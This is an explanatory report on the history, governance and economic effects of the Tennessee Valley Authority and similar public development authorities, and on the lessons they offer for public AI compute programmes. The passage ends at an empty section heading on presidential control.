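# Lessons from the Tennessee Valley Authority and other state development authorities for public AI infrastructure

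## What is a state development authority, and why compare it with public AI programmes?

A state development authority is a public body, with its own legal identity, that builds and runs infrastructure to develop a region. The best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government founded in 1933 to control a river, generate electricity and raise living standards across parts of seven southern states. The Bonneville Power Administration followed in the Pacific Northwest in 1937, and both still operate. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) reports that the TVA is now the third-largest generator of electricity in the United States. It reaches about ten million people through 153 local power companies, the municipal and cooperative distributors that buy its electricity and resell it to homes and businesses.

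Governments now face a choice about computing for artificial intelligence similar to the one earlier governments faced about rivers and power. The computers are expensive, private companies own most of them, and many people outside those companies want to use them. Some governments have started to pay for their own. The older development authorities have been running for about ninety years, so governments can study what happens to such bodies after they are founded.

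### The quarrel over Muscle Shoals

The TVA grew out of a dispute over war surplus. During the First World War, the federal government started a hydroelectric dam, later named Wilson Dam, and built two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, on the Tennessee River. Nitrates are used in both explosives and fertiliser, so the site was still valuable after the war. Spartacus Educational's *Tennessee Valley Authority* puts the cost of the hydroelectric plant at $145 million. Advocates of public power wanted the government to keep the site and run it. Private utilities fought them, and the dam stood largely idle during the dispute, according to *Crisis Behind The TVA* in the magazine Invention & Technology.

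George Norris, a progressive Republican senator from Nebraska, twice got a bill for public operation through Congress. President Coolidge vetoed the first in 1928. Norris submitted an identical bill in 1930, according to the encyclopedia article *Tennessee Valley Authority 1933-1939*, and President Hoover vetoed it in 1931. Both presidents objected that a government-owned plant would amount to socialist planning.

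The Depression changed the politics. In 1933 income per head in the Valley was 44 percent of the national average, and erosion had ruined or damaged seven million acres of farmland, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. The new president, Franklin Roosevelt, had already proposed in 1929, as governor of New York, that the state build dams on the St Lawrence and offer the electricity to private utilities only if they cut their rates, according to the TVA's own history.

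In *Call for Legislation to Create the Tennessee Valley Authority*, Roosevelt (1933) told Congress on 10 April that Muscle Shoals was a small part of the river's potential. He wanted planning for the entire watershed, covering floods, soil, forests, farmland and industry. If the experiment worked, he hoped to repeat it in other river basins. He proposed putting a corporation in charge, "clothed with the power of Government" but with "the flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise".

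Wendell Willkie was president of Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company that controlled nearly all the operating utilities in the Valley. He proposed instead that the TVA sell its electricity to those utilities, which would resell it at a profit, and he warned that the bill would make some $400 million of his corporation's securities worthless. Congress passed the bill anyway, and Roosevelt signed the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* on 18 May.

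### What Congress created

Roosevelt's phrase about power and flexibility corresponds to particular clauses of the Act. On the side of government power, the TVA could take land by eminent domain, which means compulsory purchase, and could issue up to $50 million of bonds on the credit of the United States. The flexibility came from making it a "body corporate". It could sue, sign contracts, hold property and hire staff outside the civil service rules, and it had its main office near Muscle Shoals and not in Washington. The President appointed three directors, with the Senate's consent, to nine-year terms. (Later laws changed both the board and the funding.)

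An organisation of this sort is a government corporation, a state-owned agency that sells a product and should cover much of its cost from sales. One example is a national post office funded mainly by stamps and parcel fees. Despite the name, a government corporation has no private shareholders. Welton and colleagues cite a Supreme Court ruling that the label did not stop another New Deal-era corporation from being a government agency.

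The Act's long title lists navigation, flood control, reforestation, the use of poor farmland, agricultural and industrial development, and national defence, but not electricity. The clause on sales treats electricity as "surplus power" left over from the corporation's own operations. This wording probably reflected legal caution as much as modest aims. Congress had clear authority over defence and navigable rivers, but the utilities soon argued in court that the federal government had no constitutional right to sell electricity.

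These aims also compete for the same water. A reservoir protects best against floods when it is empty before heavy rain, but it generates the most electricity when it is full. Congress set the priority in section 23, which calls for as much electricity as flood control and navigation allow. Section 11 ranks the customers, with homes and farms first. Sales to industry were a secondary purpose, useful mainly because steady demand and revenue from factories would help keep household rates low.

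Congress gave the TVA less power over regional planning than Roosevelt had asked for. He wanted the Authority to have the power to plan the Valley's development and carry out those plans. Sections 22 and 23 of the TVA Act instead authorise the President to make surveys and general plans, within the funds Congress provides, and to recommend further laws. So the TVA started with clear powers over dams and electricity and much vaguer ones over social and economic life.

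The agency's early history fits that imbalance. The first directors quarrelled about priorities, and David Lilienthal, a utility lawyer who put electricity first, prevailed. Welton and colleagues describe an agency that put much of its early effort into power plants and transmission lines. By 1940 the public had come to see power as the Act's main purpose. Roosevelt (1940), in *Message to Congress on the Tennessee Valley Authority*, called this an "utter fallacy" and said power was "ultimately only a relatively small part" of the experiment. He may well have intended that, but it was already doubtful that the agency was heading that way.

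### How Bonneville differs

Bonneville is a narrower institution. The Bonneville Project Act (U.S. Congress, 1937) split the work between two departments. The Secretary of War and the Army's engineers would finish and run the dam at Bonneville, on the Columbia River. An administrator, appointed by and answerable to the Secretary of the Interior, would build transmission lines and sell the electricity. The administrator drew up the rates, which took effect only after the Federal Power Commission, a separate regulator, approved them.

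Congress described this arrangement as provisional, pending a permanent administration for the Columbia basin, but its outline has survived. Bonneville, or BPA, is now part of the Department of Energy. It sells power from 31 federal dams that the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation operate, and it owns more than 15,000 circuit miles of high-voltage line. The Congressional Research Service's *The Power Marketing Administrations* (2019) puts its share of the high-voltage lines in its territory at about 75 percent. Bonneville fits the definition of a development authority only loosely because, although it is a distinct organisation, it sits inside a department and signs contracts in the name of the United States. Its influence on its region comes from owning the transmission lines and deciding who gets the power.

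Congress decided much of that second point in advance. To prevent "monopolization" of the electricity "by limited groups", it gave public bodies and cooperatives, known as preference customers, priority over private buyers.

Under Bonneville's preference clause, if a town and a private company applied for the same electricity, the town got it. Many towns had no electric utility in 1937, so the administrator had to reserve half of the output for public bodies and cooperatives until January 1941, and give communities reasonable time to hold elections and sell bonds. Private companies could buy the unused part of this reserve only temporarily. Contracts with private utilities had to let the administrator cancel on five years' notice if preference customers came to need the power. The TVA Act also contains a preference clause and a similar right to cancel, but it does not reserve half of the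 output. The principle has spread, and the American Public Power Association (2026), a trade body for public utilities, counts about 1,200 preference customers of Bonneville and its three sister agencies in 34 states.

### Who pays, and how anyone can tell whether the price is fair

A local power company's customers, known as ratepayers, cover its costs through their electricity bills. Those costs can include the utility's mistakes, such as a power station it abandoned half-built. Ratepayers usually have no other supplier to switch to, whereas taxpayers can at least vote against a government that wasted their money.

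Roosevelt proposed public power as a response to the worry that private utilities overcharged such captive customers. In a 1932 campaign speech in Portland, Oregon, which Welton and colleagues quote, he presented it as a national yardstick to "prevent extortion against the public". A yardstick here is a public supplier whose costs and prices show whether private suppliers charge too much. For example, drivers can judge a private garage's price by comparing it with a town-owned car park across the street that charges half as much.

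The measurement is harder for a dam than for a car park, since a dam produces several things at once. Somebody has to decide how much of its cost to charge to electricity and how much to flood control or navigation, and a smaller share for electricity makes public power look cheaper. Under section 14 of the 1933 Act, the TVA's own board made this division, which became final once the President approved it. For Bonneville, Congress gave the job to the Federal Power Commission, a more convincing arrangement because the commission was not the supplier.

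### Compute, and who owns it

The scarce input in AI is computing capacity, or compute. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), calls it a critical input to developing, training and deploying AI systems. Most compute comes from accelerators, which are specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that developers use to train and run their models. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in "H100 equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

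Public compute is computing capacity for AI that a public body owns or pays for and allocates to users by public rules. A national AI programme is a broader government effort to build or direct AI capability for national purposes, such as science or security. It may include public compute, or it may consist mostly of contracts with private firms.

Private AI computing capacity is much larger than public capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the global total grew from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public capacity also grew over that period, by 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year. The estimate is based on the clusters in Epoch AI's database, so it is a good guide to the trend but a rougher guide to the exact level.

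Ownership within the private sector is concentrated as well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI dataset that tracks chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of the compute they use. Companies also seem to own most of the computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and they made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025.

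In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) made an early case for governments having their own AI capacity. They argued for public AI models, which go a step beyond public compute, but most of their reasons apply to both. Officials who build AI systems gain practical experience that they would not get from writing rules for other people's systems. Researchers could study the inner workings of a public model, whereas private firms often keep theirs closed. An industry that depends on one or two private operators is exposed if those operators change their policies.

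Vincent and colleagues also named the largest risk, that a public service will become irrelevant if it isn't good enough to compete with private ones. Judging by the ownership figures, this risk seems more serious for a public rival to the leading models than for a shared facility. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the existing American and European schemes as shared facilities that pool publicly funded capacity for broad access.

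### How far the comparison goes

The TVA and public AI programmes have enough in common to make a comparison useful. Both concern infrastructure that costs a great deal before it earns anything. Willkie's holding company dominated power in the Valley, much as the five large technology companies dominate compute. Supporters of public power and of public compute both expect public ownership to reach people whom private suppliers serve badly or not at all. The TVA is also a model in the current debate over AI's demand for electricity. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) proposes a national government corporation, modelled on the TVA, that would build power plants and transmission lines and be partly funded by a tax on data centres.

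Public AI programmes also differ from power authorities. Utilities had left much of the rural Tennessee Valley without electricity, whereas anyone with money can now rent accelerators from large companies or dozens of smaller ones. A power authority is tied to its river, while people can use a computer from anywhere. Compute is also less uniform than electricity. Epoch AI cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the task, so a public price for computing would be a less exact yardstick than a price per kilowatt-hour.

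This kind of analogy can suggest hypotheses but cannot prove them on its own. The TVA brought cheap power to farms, but that is no evidence that a public computing agency would bring cheap compute to universities. The comparison does suggest questions to investigate, such as whether a written right of preference still protects small users decades later, when large customers offer steadier revenue. Four issues need testing in this way.

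The first is control. In 1933 the President chose the directors, Congress could remove any of them by a resolution of both houses, and the Comptroller General audited the books at least once a year. Only the later history can show whether such powers remain effective once an agency earns its own income.

Capture occurs when a group that a public body serves or regulates steers it at the expense of its wider purpose. The Act allowed the TVA to distribute fertiliser through county agents and agricultural colleges, which let established farm institutions help decide who benefited. A computing agency that relies on chip vendors to build its machines, or on well-known laboratories to allocate time on them, could become vulnerable to capture in the same way.

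Building reservoirs displaced people. Under the Act, a court appointed three commissioners from outside the locality to value the land, and after payment the court could evict both the owner and any tenants. The parallel with data centres is weaker here because they do not require flooding land, but they may burden neighbours through higher electricity bills. In Pennsylvania, where data-centre construction has accelerated, average bills rose 13 percent in one year, according to Phenomenal World.

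The last point of comparison is public participation. Valley residents did not elect the TVA's directors, and the Act left cooperation with states, local governments and cooperatives largely to the discretion of the President and the board. Vincent and colleagues expect public AI to give citizens a more direct say than regulation does, though they add that its form, from public hearings to a vote, would depend on how each government sets up the institution.

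## Did the TVA make its region richer, and did copies of it work?

The usual evidence for the TVA's success is the growth of incomes in the Valley. Income per head there rose from 44 percent of the national average in 1933 to 61 percent by 1953, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. This is weak evidence that the TVA caused the rise, because incomes were catching up across the whole South.

Between 1929 and 1948, income per head grew by 197 percent in the 122 counties of the river basin and by 107 percent in the country as a whole. In the Southeast, most of which the TVA did not serve, it grew by 178 percent. The Southeast therefore matched roughly four-fifths of the Valley's growth above the national rate. The remaining fifth could be due to the TVA or to something else about the Valley, such as how poor it was to begin with. To separate the two, researchers need to compare the Valley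 with places that were similar to it before 1933.

### The Valley against its near-twins

Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, made the most thorough comparison of this kind. They used census data from 1900 to 2000 to compare the 163 counties in the TVA's service area with three groups: other counties nationwide, other southern counties, and 828 counties in the areas of six regional authorities that Congress considered but never created. The last group is especially useful because the proposed authorities were modeled on the TVA, and Kline and Moretti argue that the bills failed for political reasons that had little to do with the regions' economic prospects.

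The method first fits a regression to counties outside the TVA, relating each county's later growth to 38 characteristics measured in 1920 and 1930, including wages, literacy and the share of workers in farming. It then applies that formula to the TVA counties' characteristics to predict how those counties would have grown without the TVA. The estimated effect is the actual growth minus the prediction. The method excludes counties bordering the TVA area, since the programme might have affected those too.

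As a check, they ran the same exercise on 1900 to 1940, before most of the federal money arrived, and found no significant differences after adjusting for the characteristics. About 73 percent of federal transfers to the TVA came between 1940 and 1958. At the peak, from 1950 to 1955, the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, or a tenth of its income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to pay for its operations and investment from sales and borrowing, and the subsidy soon became negligible.

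The table gives Kline and Moretti's estimates of how much faster or slower employment grew in TVA counties, in percentage points per decade.

| Comparison group | Farming, 1940–60 | Farming, 1960–2000 | Manufacturing, 1940–60 | Manufacturing, 1960–2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of the US | +10.6 | −13.4 | +11.4 | +3.3 |
| Rest of the South | +10.6 | −13.0 | +11.6 | +3.5 |
| Proposed authorities | +11.9 | −16.6 | +9.7 | +3.2 |

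Farm employment rose while the subsidies lasted, but the gain then disappeared. Manufacturing kept growing faster than elsewhere for forty years after the subsidies ended, though by a smaller margin than before. The results are nearly the same with all three comparison groups, which is reassuring because the groups are unlikely to share the same hidden bias.

Median family income in the Valley grew 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points a decade faster than in the comparison groups between 1950 and 2000, which adds up to 11 to 13 percent over the half-century. The difference is statistically significant against the South and the proposed authorities but not against the whole country. It leaves out the 1940s because Kline and Moretti had no county figures on family income for that decade. Factory wages hardly changed relative to the comparison groups, probably because plenty of workers were willing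 to leave farms or move in from other regions. Incomes rose because the Valley gained factory jobs, which paid better than farm jobs.

The comparison regions also got public works. The Columbia basin got the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams, and in 1944 Congress approved a large programme of federal dams on the Missouri. So the estimates are closer to the effect of a TVA compared with ordinary federal development than compared with no federal development. That is arguably the more useful comparison for a government deciding how to organise a programme it plans to fund anyway.

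An older study, Hileman and Martin's *The Economic Impact of Public Investment in Water Resources* (1976), reached a compatible result by comparing the TVA area with surrounding parts of the same states from 1940 to 1970. By 1970 the TVA counties had significantly more manufacturing capital per head, whether they were urban or remote. Incomes were significantly higher only in the "hinterland" counties, those whose main town was at least 60 miles from a metropolitan centre. Few differences of any kind were statistically significant before 1970, almost four decades after the TVA began. The study may understate the TVA's effect because the comparison area included Atlanta's surroundings and the Virginia suburbs of Washington, which both boomed for reasons unrelated to the TVA.

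### Was the gain a transfer from somewhere else?

A factory that opens in Tennessee might otherwise have opened in Ohio. If so, federal taxpayers paid to move economic activity to the Valley from another region.

One argument against this worry relies on agglomeration, the tendency of firms to become more productive when they are close to other firms. A town with ten textile mills has more trained mechanics, more parts suppliers and more people who have learned from each other's mistakes than a town with one. If agglomeration is strong enough, a temporary subsidy could give a poor region what economists call a "big push", moving it past a threshold after which growth would sustain itself.

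But the places that lose firms also lose some of these benefits. In Kline and Moretti's model, what matters is the agglomeration elasticity, written σ, which is the percentage change in productivity when manufacturing employment per square mile rises by one percent. Moving a worker from county i to county j raises national output only if

(Yᵢ/Lᵢ)(1 − α − β + σᵢ) < (Yⱼ/Lⱼ)(1 − α − β + σⱼ),

where Y/L is output per worker and 1 − α − β is labour's share of output. If output per worker is the same in both places, the condition reduces to σⱼ being larger than σᵢ.

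Suppose σ is 0.2 everywhere, which is close to their estimate, and 100 workers move from a county with 10,000 factory workers to a second county of equal area with 1,000. Density in the second county rises by 10 percent, which raises productivity there by 2 percent and adds the output of about 20 workers. Density in the first county falls by 1 percent, which lowers productivity there by 0.2 percent. Across 10,000 workers, that is a loss of about 20 workers' output, so the nation gains nothing from the move.

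A 10 percent rise in the number of factory workers per square mile raised the demand for labour by 4 to 4.7 percent, whether a county had little industry or a lot. One extra worker per square mile raised demand by 9.7 percent in counties with little industry and had almost no effect in dense ones. That difference seems to favour moving industry to poor regions, but Kline and Moretti conclude that losses elsewhere fully offset the Valley's agglomeration gains. They also found no density threshold at which the percentage effect changed sharply. They estimate that the Valley's manufacturing advantage will eventually fade as the original investments wear out.

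The country still gained, because the dams, roads and navigation channel directly made factories more productive. Kline and Moretti estimate that this raised manufacturing productivity by about 8.7 percent in the Valley between 1940 and 1960, or 0.3 percent nationally. They value the benefits at $23.8 billion to $36.5 billion, depending on how labour supply responds, compared with the $17.3 billion that Congress appropriated for the TVA. That is roughly $1.40 to $2.10 in benefits per dollar appropriated.

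These figures depend heavily on the model because there is no United States without the TVA to compare against, and Kline and Moretti caution that some of the model's assumptions about labour markets cannot be verified. The costs include only federal money, not the losses of families displaced by the reservoirs. The benefits include workers' gains from higher manufacturing productivity but leave out flood protection. Still, the result gives a fairly clear test for later programmes. The national case for a public investment is good if it makes production cheaper or better, and poor if it mainly changes where production happens.

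### Was it the electricity?

The economic historian Carl Kitchens reached a much less favourable verdict. In *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development* (2014), he followed southern counties from 1929 to 1955 and concluded that the TVA had little impact on economic growth in the South. He attributed this to the agency's institutional history and to the contracts it signed to expand its territory.

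His design differs from Kline and Moretti's. He collected the dates and prices of the TVA's power contracts from archives and asked whether counties that received its electricity grew faster than others in the same state and year. The TVA did not choose those counties at random, so in an early version of the work he used distance from its dams to isolate the effect of access to power. This approach assumes that being near a dam affects a county only through electricity, which is open to some doubt because dams also flooded farmland and brought construction jobs.

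According to the project report on this research, republished on the grant-records website Grantome, TVA power did not stimulate retail or manufacturing activity in the counties that received it, and households there did not pay significantly less than customers of private utilities. This is probably because private companies had already wired much of the region and then sold their lines to the TVA, so in many towns the TVA mainly took over an existing supply. Large manufacturers did get lower rates, according to Kline and Moretti's summary of an early version of the research, but the effect on manufacturing value added was limited. The raw figures also show little advantage for the Valley in the TVA's first years. Retail sales per head rose 72 percent there between 1933 and 1939, compared with 68 percent nationally.

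The same project found that new TVA reservoirs spread malaria by giving mosquitoes standing water to breed in. Malaria deaths near newly completed dams rose by about 40 percent, and recorded malaria illness more than doubled. The TVA later brought the disease down by varying the water levels in its reservoirs. The project estimated that the economic cost of the malaria offset most of the local stimulus from TVA spending.

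The two studies conflict partly because Kitchens compared places within the region by their access to TVA power, whereas Kline and Moretti compared the whole region with places outside it. The effect of a road or navigable river that helped every county in the Valley would appear in Kline and Moretti's results but mostly drop out of Kitchens's. Kline and Moretti suggest that changes in the electricity market may not be the only explanation for their findings.

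This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Kitchens's conclusion covers growth in the South as well as electricity. The years he studies also overlap heavily with 1940 to 1960, when Kline and Moretti find their largest gains in manufacturing, so slow effects cannot explain the gap. Most plausibly, the TVA's construction programme as a whole sped up industrialisation, and cheap household power, which the TVA's supporters advertised most, contributed less than they believed.

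Evidence from outside the Valley supports the same conclusion. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) examines the Rural Electrification Administration, a New Deal agency that lent money to build rural power lines. The loans raised crop output and productivity but had much smaller effects outside farming. Borrowers repaid nearly all of the loans, so the farm gains cost taxpayers little and did not require a regional authority. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, which covers 1930 to 1960 and the following decades, also reports little short-run change outside agriculture. However, counties that got electricity early grew faster for decades afterward, so a study that stops in 1955 could miss part of the benefit.

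### Did the yardstick bring private prices down?

Supporters of the TVA thought Roosevelt's yardstick had worked. *The TVA Experiment After Two Decades*, an article from the 1950s, reports that the average national electricity rate had fallen 60 percent since the TVA began selling power. The TVA made a more modest claim in its own report for 1947. According to Time's *the administration still going strong*, it said rural customers in the Valley paid 16 percent less than the national average.

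Neither figure shows that the TVA pushed other suppliers to lower their prices. Electricity was already getting cheaper before 1933, as power stations grew larger and more efficient, and that would probably have continued without the TVA. A useful test would compare prices across many towns, some with public suppliers and some with private ones.

Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared electricity prices in more than 15,000 markets, covering nearly all the electricity that American homes used. Earlier research on large cities had found that public suppliers charged less than private ones. In this larger dataset, the difference was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940 for typical levels of use.

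A successful yardstick would also close the gap between public and private prices, because private companies would cut theirs to match, so a narrow gap doesn't prove that the yardstick failed. Kitchens and Jaworski favour roughly this kind of explanation, in which private companies kept prices down because any town could threaten to buy or build its own utility if residents complained enough. Elections and the growth of private supply restrained public utilities in turn. The TVA's example seems to have played only a small part, and probably mattered less than the threat of takeover in thousands of towns, because the gap was already narrow in 1935, when the agency had barely begun to sell power.

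Critics also dispute whether the TVA's prices were a fair yardstick. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority* notes that the TVA sold hydropower for as much as 60 percent less than nearby private utilities charged, and attributes this to taxpayer subsidy. That figure is a maximum, so it is consistent with Kitchens's finding that household prices were not significantly lower overall. The objection is sound, because a supplier with free capital and no federal income tax can undercut even an efficient private firm, so its lower price is weak evidence that the firm is overcharging. The TVA's prices are more informative now that it has gone decades without a large subsidy, and Welton and colleagues find that it delivers cheaper and cleaner electricity than investor-owned utilities. But it still has the dams that appropriations helped to build, which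 complicates this comparison too. A public yardstick for computing prices would need to account for subsidies just as carefully.

### Why there was only one TVA

Roosevelt had hoped to repeat the TVA in other river basins. On 3 June 1937, Senator Norris introduced a bill for seven new authorities that would together cover the country. Newspapers expected it to pass, but it failed. Kline and Moretti summarise the historian William Leuchtenburg's account of the defeat, from his 1952 article on the "Seven Little TVAs".

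Much of the damage to the bill came from Roosevelt's own administration. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, and Harry Woodring, the Secretary of War, said they would accept regional authorities only if these were limited to planning. Both had existing work to protect, since the Army's engineers built dams and Wallace's department ran soil and farm programmes. Roosevelt's planning advisers disliked parts of the bill that conflicted with their own ideas, which they never proposed as legislation. Power companies and Senator Copeland of New York opposed letting the new authorities generate electricity.

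Roosevelt then asked his staff to redraft the bill in the weaker form that Wallace and Woodring wanted. Joseph Mansfield, who chaired the House committee on rivers and harbours, introduced another weaker version with different provisions. Supporters were now divided among several plans, and none passed. The idea revived near the end of the war, and in 1945 Congress had ten valley-authority bills before it, but none attracted enough support.

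The TVA had been easier to create because the government already owned the dam and nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals and Congress acted during the emergency of Roosevelt's first hundred days. By 1937 the emergency had eased, and federal departments had noticed what an independent authority would take from them. A new public body for AI would face similar rivals wherever existing agencies already buy computers and fund research.

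### Three foreign descendants

The TVA model was copied more widely abroad than in the United States, at least on paper. By 1950 some thirty foreign projects resembled the TVA to some degree, and visitors came steadily to the Valley to see how it worked. Foreign governments could copy the dams and the name more easily than the conditions that had made the original possible.

India's Damodar Valley Corporation is probably the closest copy of the TVA. The Damodar rises in the hills of what was then Bihar and flows into the plains of West Bengal, which it often flooded. In 1943, during the Second World War, a flood cut the road and rail links to Calcutta. The government brought in W. L. Voorduin, a TVA engineer, who in 1944 proposed a linked system of dams for flood control, irrigation, power and navigation. In 1948 the new Indian parliament passed the Damodar Valley Corporation Act, which created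 a public corporation responsible for the whole valley.

India's Damodar corporation kept the TVA's corporate form and combination of purposes. The TVA answered to one national government, which also paid for it, but the Damodar corporation had to satisfy three governments because the Act split its capital costs among the central government, Bihar and West Bengal. Their interests differed sharply. Bihar had to give up most of the land for reservoirs, and its villagers lost their homes, while West Bengal received the flood protection and most of the irrigation water.

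Between 1953 and 1959 the corporation built four of the roughly eight main dams Voorduin had planned. It also failed to acquire all the land it needed to fill the two largest reservoirs to their intended flood level. The dams lower flood peaks, but West Bengal has continued to have serious floods, including a disastrous one in 1978. In the 1960s the corporation handed the irrigation works to West Bengal's government. Meanwhile it built coal-fired power stations to supply the valley's mines, steelworks and railways, and became mainly a power company, much as the TVA did. It succeeded as an electricity supplier but achieved only part of its purpose as an authority for the whole river.

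Afghanistan's Helmand Valley project copied less of the institution and went worse. It began as a construction contract in 1946, when the royal government hired Morrison-Knudsen, an American firm that had helped build the Hoover Dam, to work on canals and dams in the dry south of the country. The government ran short of money, and in 1949 the US Export-Import Bank lent it $21 million. The Helmand Valley Authority was not created until 1952, after the contractor had decided much of the engineering. The large dams on the Arghandab and Helmand rivers were complete by 1953.

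The Helmand project's planners meant to settle nomads and landless families on newly irrigated land. In several of the new settlements, a hard layer under thin soil kept water from draining away. Irrigation raised the water table, and as the water evaporated it left salt at the surface, which damaged the crops. Proper soil surveys and drains would have reduced the problem, but the government and its contractor had economised on both. Some settlers gave up and left. Electricity, which gave the TVA its own income, came very late, as the Kajaki dam on the Helmand had no power station until 1975. American aid paid for drainage and better seed in the later years, and harvests improved in places before war ended the work in 1979.

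The Helmand authority therefore had dams but lacked the revenue and local expertise that had supported the TVA. In Tennessee, county agents and staff at agricultural colleges already knew the soil, and private utilities had built power lines that the TVA could buy. Afghanistan had to create its own equivalents while borrowing in dollars to pay a foreign contractor.

Australia's Snowy Mountains scheme is the success among the three, partly because its founders gave it narrower goals. The federal parliament created the Snowy Mountains Hydro-electric Authority in 1949 to collect water that ran to the coast, send it through tunnels to the dry inland side of the mountains, and generate electricity on the way down. The authority adopted the American idea of a single public body with its own staff and budget, and it sent engineers to train with the US Bureau of Reclamation. It left out the TVA's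 ambition to reform farming and plan a region's social life.

Here too, politics caused difficulty. New South Wales and Victoria had argued for years over whether to use the water for irrigation or power, and the federal government relied on its defence powers to begin without a full agreement. It reached one with the states in the late 1950s, when construction was well under way. Federal loans funded the 25 years of building, and electricity sales to established grids repaid them. By 1974 the authority had finished 16 large dams and seven power stations at a cost of about A$820 million.

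Most of the benefit went to irrigators further inland and to electricity users in distant cities, so the scheme is better evidence that a public authority can finish a large, well-defined project than evidence that it can enrich the place where it builds. The scheme also cut the Snowy River's flow below the dam at Jindabyne to about one percent of its natural level, and around 2000 the governments agreed to start returning some of the water.

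## Who has been able to control the TVA?

Until 1959 the TVA depended on Congress for most of the money it needed to grow. The President chose its three full-time directors, but they could build a new dam or power station only if Congress agreed to pay for it. A series of laws has since moved control away from Congress, mostly to the TVA's own management.

### The bargain of 1959

Congress's annual vote on the TVA's funding nearly stopped the agency's growth in the 1950s. Demand for electricity had outgrown what the dams could supply, partly because federal atomic plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah were using up to half of the TVA's output. The TVA asked for appropriations to expand, but private utilities around the Valley lobbied against the request and Congress refused it. A 1947 law also barred the TVA from spending its surplus earnings on new generation. In 1955 a task force under Herbert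 Hoover, who as president had vetoed public operation of Muscle Shoals, recommended winding up the agency, but the Democratic majority in Congress refused to sell it.

Welton and colleagues recount that the TVA's directors came to see dependence on Congress as a threat to the agency's existence, and asked for the right to finance it themselves. Neighbouring utilities objected because a TVA that could borrow freely might sell cheap public power far beyond the Valley. In 1959, Congress settled the dispute by giving each side what it most wanted. The TVA could now sell bonds, at first up to $750 million, and no longer needed appropriations for its power system. In exchange, the law confined it to the territory it had served on 1 July 1957, a limit known as the fence.

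The TVA's managers gained the most from this bargain, since they could now plan power stations without an annual vote in Congress. Private utilities got a permanent boundary around the TVA's service area. Congress gave up its strongest means of controlling the agency and largely lost interest in it.

The 1959 law confined the TVA to its service area but did not stop competitors from selling power there. In 1992, Congress allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to make utilities carry other suppliers' power over their lines. The TVA secured an exemption for power used inside its service area, which protected it from competitors. An outside supplier can therefore reach a town in the Valley only if the TVA agrees to carry the electricity or the town finds another connection. This time the local power companies lost out, because they did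 not get the choice of suppliers that the law gave utilities elsewhere.

### A more corporate TVA

After 1959, Congress still paid for the TVA's other work, such as flood control, navigation and the care of reservoirs and shorelines. It ended those appropriations in 1999, and the TVA has since had to fund the work from electricity sales and user fees. Spending on it fell from about $141 million a year in the late 1990s to $65 million in 2010, and has since recovered to about $75 million, or 0.7 percent of the TVA's budget.

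Taxpayers outside the Valley gained from this change because ratepayers took over the costs. Congress lost its last yearly vote on the agency. People who relied on the non-power programmes also lost influence, because the TVA Act requires the agency to keep rates as low as is feasible, and spending on shorelines now makes that harder.

By then the TVA had about $26 billion of debt, most of it from building nuclear reactors, and critics in Congress wanted tighter oversight. In 1999, Senators Mitch McConnell and Jim Bunning of Kentucky proposed subjecting the agency to regulation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and to the antitrust laws. Congress instead changed the TVA's leadership through a law that took effect in 2005. Nine part-time directors with five-year terms replaced the three full-time ones. The new board had to hire a full-time chief executive, preferably someone with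 experience in the electricity industry and strong financial skills.

The local power companies' trade association supported the new structure, as did the TVA's chairman, Bill Baxter. He expected a strong executive to respond to the market as quickly as a private utility would. The chief executive gained the most power. The directors became supervisors instead of managers, which put the President one step further from the person who runs the agency. Valley residents were guaranteed seven seats on the board, but they do not vote on who fills them.

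### What Congress can still do

Congress can rewrite the TVA Act at any time, but it rarely watches the TVA closely enough to do so. Welton and colleagues (2025) found only one congressional oversight hearing on the TVA this century, held after the 2008 coal-ash spill at its Kingston plant.

The limit on the TVA's debt gives Congress more leverage. Congress raised it to $30 billion in 1979 to pay for reactors and has not changed it since. Inflation has cut its value by more than three-quarters, so a limit that once left the TVA almost free to borrow now constrains it. Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, accepts in its campaign page *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* that the TVA needs to borrow more, but wants Congress to pass the TVA Transparency Act first. That bill would open the board's committee meetings to the public. In these meetings, directors draft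 resolutions and recommend how the full board should vote. The tactic makes sense because the TVA rarely needs anything else from Congress.

Senators from the region have more regular influence because the Senate confirms directors. *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026) reports that four of President Trump's nominees gave money to Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other Republicans during their confirmation proceedings. The nominees had an obvious reason to want Blackburn's goodwill, but the gifts do not show that she traded her support for money.

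### What a president can do

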